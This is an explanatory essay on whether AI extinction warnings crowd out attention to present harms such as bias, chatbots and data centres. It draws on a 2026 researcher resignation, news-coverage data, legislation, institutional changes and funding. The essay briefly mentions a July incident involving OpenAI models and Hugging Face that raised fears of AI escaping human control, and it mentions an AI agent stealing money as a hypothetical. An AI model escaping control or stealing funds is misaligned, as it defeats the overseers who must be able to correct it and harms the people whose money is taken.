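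That verdict means that critics had not proved their case, but they could still be right. Much of the evidence consists of single examples, and Google's response to an embarrassing product is little evidence of what the company told legislators in private. One of the paper's authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks. But companies can benefit from the distraction argument too. Swoboda and colleagues quote a version of it from Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs.

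They rely partly on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who checked the claim against five indicators: new policies, Google searches, the social media followings of people who work on present harms, grants to their organisations, and the history of environmentalism. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, although the risk of extinction had been in the news for months. Prominent critics of current AI gained followers at least as fast during that spring's coverage of extinction risk as before it.

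In Grunewald's statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk reduced searches about copyright by 0.3 standard deviations and raised searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, by the same amount. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The comparison with environmentalism was less reassuring, because the few environmentalists who care only about immediate problems such as habitat loss complain that climate change takes all the attention.

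Extinction warnings could displace attention to present harms even while interest in those harms rises. Suppose newspapers ran 100 stories a month about biased AI before an extinction warning and 130 afterwards. If they would have run 150 without the warning, it displaced 20 stories. If they would have run 100, it may have added 30. ChatGPT was raising interest in almost everything about AI in 2023, so Grunewald's figures fit either case. Grunewald acknowledges that the model probably leaves out other causes, and calls the evidence weak.

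### Coxon's resignation and the critics' reasons

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). An incident in July involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face had already made people worry about AI escaping human control.

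Coxon's former colleagues largely agreed. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, an estimate Hinton called "not unreasonable" on British television. The blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as agreeing with Coxon much more than disagreeing, and adds that Amodei then published a plan to keep building. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that Anthropic had removed from its charter a pledge to stop developing models whose risks it could not control.

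Within a week, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all urged a slowdown. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026), a columnist at The Intercept, found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. In Lennard's view, presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and salvation invited people to ignore both data centres and AI's use in war. Lennard doesn't claim to know whether the executives are sincere, but argues that either way their warnings are a convenient way to avoid addressing known harms.

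The timing is weak evidence that the warnings were strategic, because the executives spoke just after an employee's resignation had forced them to address the subject. A company seeking permission to build a data centre also gains little by telling local residents that its product might kill them. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell during the controversy, which counts against the theory that such warnings attract investors.

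Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, accepts in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that AI poses many real risks, and he credits Coxon with revealing how people inside the companies think. But he believes that a decade of such warnings has mainly made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because investors hear that the technology is enormously important. He does not estimate how much they would have invested without the warnings. The related claim that fear of AI helped create a leading AI company has better support, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and have presented their firm as the safer one ever since.

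Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, makes a narrower complaint that doesn't depend on anyone's bad faith, in an interview with Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. He agrees that people should worry about an apocalypse but fears that they won't be able to discuss anything else. In his view, governments need policies that encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and schools need to respond to a technology that is already damaging them but could also become a universal tutor.

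Other critics object to how the public debate treats AI's power and its builders. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that exaggerating AI's capabilities has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready. Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists assume AI's builders know best how it will affect society. Hattiangadi and colleagues consider the climate damage from the race to build AI the greater danger.

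People who issue the warnings mostly reply that they are sincere. Coxon insisted that the fears were not a "marketing stunt", and the staff who publicly agreed in 2026 risked embarrassing their employer. Their sincerity is evidence against the charge of hype, but it doesn't answer Mollick's objection, because even a sincere warning can crowd out other news.

Their better reply is that the danger is large enough to deserve the attention. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable but disagree about how quickly capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover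 from failures. One podcast's guests may not represent the whole debate, but if the pattern is general, arguments about distraction are partly arguments about probability. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate could reasonably argue that all other issues distract from existential risk.

### News coverage

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, studied English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find and classify the harms in 16,312 articles that reported at least one. An article could count in several categories.

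| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Existential | 7.24% |
| Environmental | 1.86% |

Existential risk received almost four times as much coverage as environmental risk, but about a seventh as much as societal risk. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk more than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%) and environmental risk less (0.7% versus 2.4%).

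These figures make it hard to claim that extinction dominated the news by 2024. They don't show whether coverage of extinction displaced coverage of other risks, because an average over almost three years doesn't show how coverage changed after a particular warning. The sample also left out many articles behind paywalls, and the model's classifications were only moderately accurate. Mollick's complaint concerns the autumn of 2026, when coverage may have been very different. Repeating the study week by week from August to November 2026 would test that complaint much more directly.

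### Bills, laws and votes

On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of AI companies supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass Congress.

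Sanders's idea for the bill predates Coxon's resignation. Walker (2026) reported it in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. The resignation may have brought the bill more support or publicity. Sanders had also addressed the environment and energy costs in December 2025, when he called for a national moratorium on new data centres.

State legislatures have passed far more laws on harms that people already report. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, which represents technology start-ups, counts almost 100 bills on chatbots in 34 states, far more than any other category of AI bill. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that 14 states had enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar products that year. Republicans controlled eight of those states and Democrats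 six.

| Subject | Main measures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Federal bill to ban it | Unlikely to pass |
| Catastrophic risk from advanced models | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Both signed in 2025 |
| Companion chatbots | Almost 100 chatbot bills in 34 states | 14 states passed laws on companion or similar chatbots in 2026 |
| Data centres | 41 local ballot measures in 10 states | Voters sided against data centres in nearly all |

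The number of laws is a poor measure of effort, though. Nearly all the leading American developers operate in California, so one law there can reach more of the relevant companies than a dozen elsewhere. California's SB 53 requires them to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law imposes similar duties but allows 72 hours to report safety incidents, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

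The data-centre votes took place on 3 November, eight weeks after Coxon's posts. CNBC counted 41 measures to restrict construction, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026). *AI Provokes Popular Rebellion* (Bello, 2026) describes resistance over jobs and water in other countries too.

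Talk of extinction plainly didn't make voters forget about data centres, but the votes don't prove that the warnings had no effect. Many of the campaigns must have begun before September. Without the warnings, opposition might have been even stronger, or it might have been weaker if some people voted against a local data centre because they had become afraid of AI in general. Hoes and Gilardi found with headlines that one kind of fear need not reduce another.

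### What public institutions stopped doing

Public institutions provide the clearest examples of present-day harms being crowded out. When Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects linked to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle bias, misinformation and job losses. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of crowding out, but weaker than the evidence against it from the executive order.

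Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded at about the same time, initially planned to test models for biased output and discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The government said it wanted the institute to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Ministers also presented the change as part of their plan for economic growth.

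The institute dropped a present-day harm, but the government did not give extinction as the reason. The same announcement created a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and it named fraud and child sexual abuse, which are also present-day harms. The institute moved from fairness to security rather than from present harms to future ones.

Political hostility can push out both kinds of work at once. In March 2025 Wired reported that new instructions for partners of the American AI Safety Institute had replaced references to "AI safety" and "AI fairness" with a request for work on reducing "ideological bias". A change of government explains the removal of both terms better than competition between the two causes does.

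*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented social and environmental harms. The British change fits this description, as does the second International AI Safety Report, which dropped its sections on bias and the environment. A regulator that stops testing for bias will have less evidence of it, and that lack of evidence may later seem to justify the decision to stop.

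### Where the money comes from

No published total separates spending on existential risk from spending on present-day harms. Marcus guesses that people who warn of extinction have raised close to a billion dollars, perhaps more. One very large gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, who gave cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. Neither wave of warnings can have caused that gift, because both came later.

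Organisations that work on present harms have received much smaller grants, though some of those grants grew, according to Grunewald's figures. The table lists two of the Ford Foundation's main recipients, with yearly amounts calculated from the length of each grant.

| Recipient | 2021 grant | August 2023 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years ($114,000 a year) | $1.33 million over three years ($443,000 a year) |
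| Distributed AI Research Institute | $1 million over three years ($333,000 a year) | $1.1 million over two years ($550,000 a year) |

In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current effects. In October 2025 a group of ten foundations, including the MacArthur Foundation, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme on subjects such as democracy, education and work. That averages $100 million a year, which is large for this field, although actual spending may differ from the amount promised.

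These sums can't settle the question, because a gift displaces other funding only if the donor would otherwise have paid for something else. Without the Future of Life Institute, Buterin's gift might have gone to pandemic prevention, but probably not to research on hiring tools. The Ford Foundation has long funded work on inequality and had no obvious reason to switch to superintelligence. Competition is more likely within one budget, for example when a government department can fund only one AI research programme or a university can hire only one lecturer.

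El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, claims that talk of extinction has "direct, observable consequences", including misallocated funds, special treatment for the largest companies and a public that accepts present harms in exchange for safety. But the article doesn't compare any budget before and after a warning. It also relies on the claim that AI had no significant part in improving itself, which developments in 2026 have made outdated.

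Displacement of talent is just as hard to measure. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds that AI safety and AI ethics researchers work in largely separate groups, and suggests that the distraction argument helps keep them apart. If few researchers move between the groups, growth in one takes few established people from the other. It may still draw new students away, since a young computer scientist who cares about AI's dangers has to choose where to begin.

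### The opposite worry

Attention to present harms could also crowd out attention to rare catastrophes. A parent whose child became attached to a chatbot can testify to a legislature, and a town can vote on a data centre. An engineered pandemic that hasn't happened has no victims to testify, and a politician who prevents one may never get credit for it.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) criticises the EU AI Act for not directly addressing human extinction and US state AI laws for ignoring it. This criticism was fair when the paper appeared in March 2025, but the EU's code of practice and laws in California and New York have since covered loss of control or catastrophic risk more directly.

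The evidence that concern about present harms displaces concern about catastrophic risks is no better than the evidence for the reverse. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the catastrophic-risk bill SB 1047 in September 2024, the same year he signed laws against deepfakes. His stated objections were that the bill might hold back innovation and that it overlooked smaller models, which could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also addresses catastrophic risk. He therefore approved laws on both kinds of danger within about a year, and the content of the bills mattered more than a shortage of political attention.

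Industry opposition and federal policy may limit chatbot laws and catastrophic-risk laws more than the two kinds of law limit each other. OpenAI opposed earlier state bills on advanced models but, according to Engine, supported a 2026 Illinois bill that would require outside audits from 2028. If Congress overrode state AI laws, both kinds of protection could disappear.

### Resilience as a common answer

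Some measures don't require a government to decide which group is right. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want governments to reform institutions, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this will set the pace of its effects. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo.

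A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail, for example, is safer from ordinary criminals today and from much more capable AI systems later. Confirming large bank payments through a second channel stops some voice-cloning scams and would also make it harder for an AI agent to steal money. These measures would also help if smaller harms add up, as Kasirzadeh argues they could, because they reduce the lasting damage from each one.

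Resilience helps with some risks more than others. An applicant rejected by a biased tool needs a fair decision, and a town whose wells are running dry needs limits on how much water a data centre can take. Anyone who thinks a superintelligent system could defeat every defence at once will still want to stop companies from building it. Governments would also still have to set priorities when dividing the money among hospitals, banks and power grids. But a better-prepared hospital is useful even if the forecasts of extinction turn out to be wrong.
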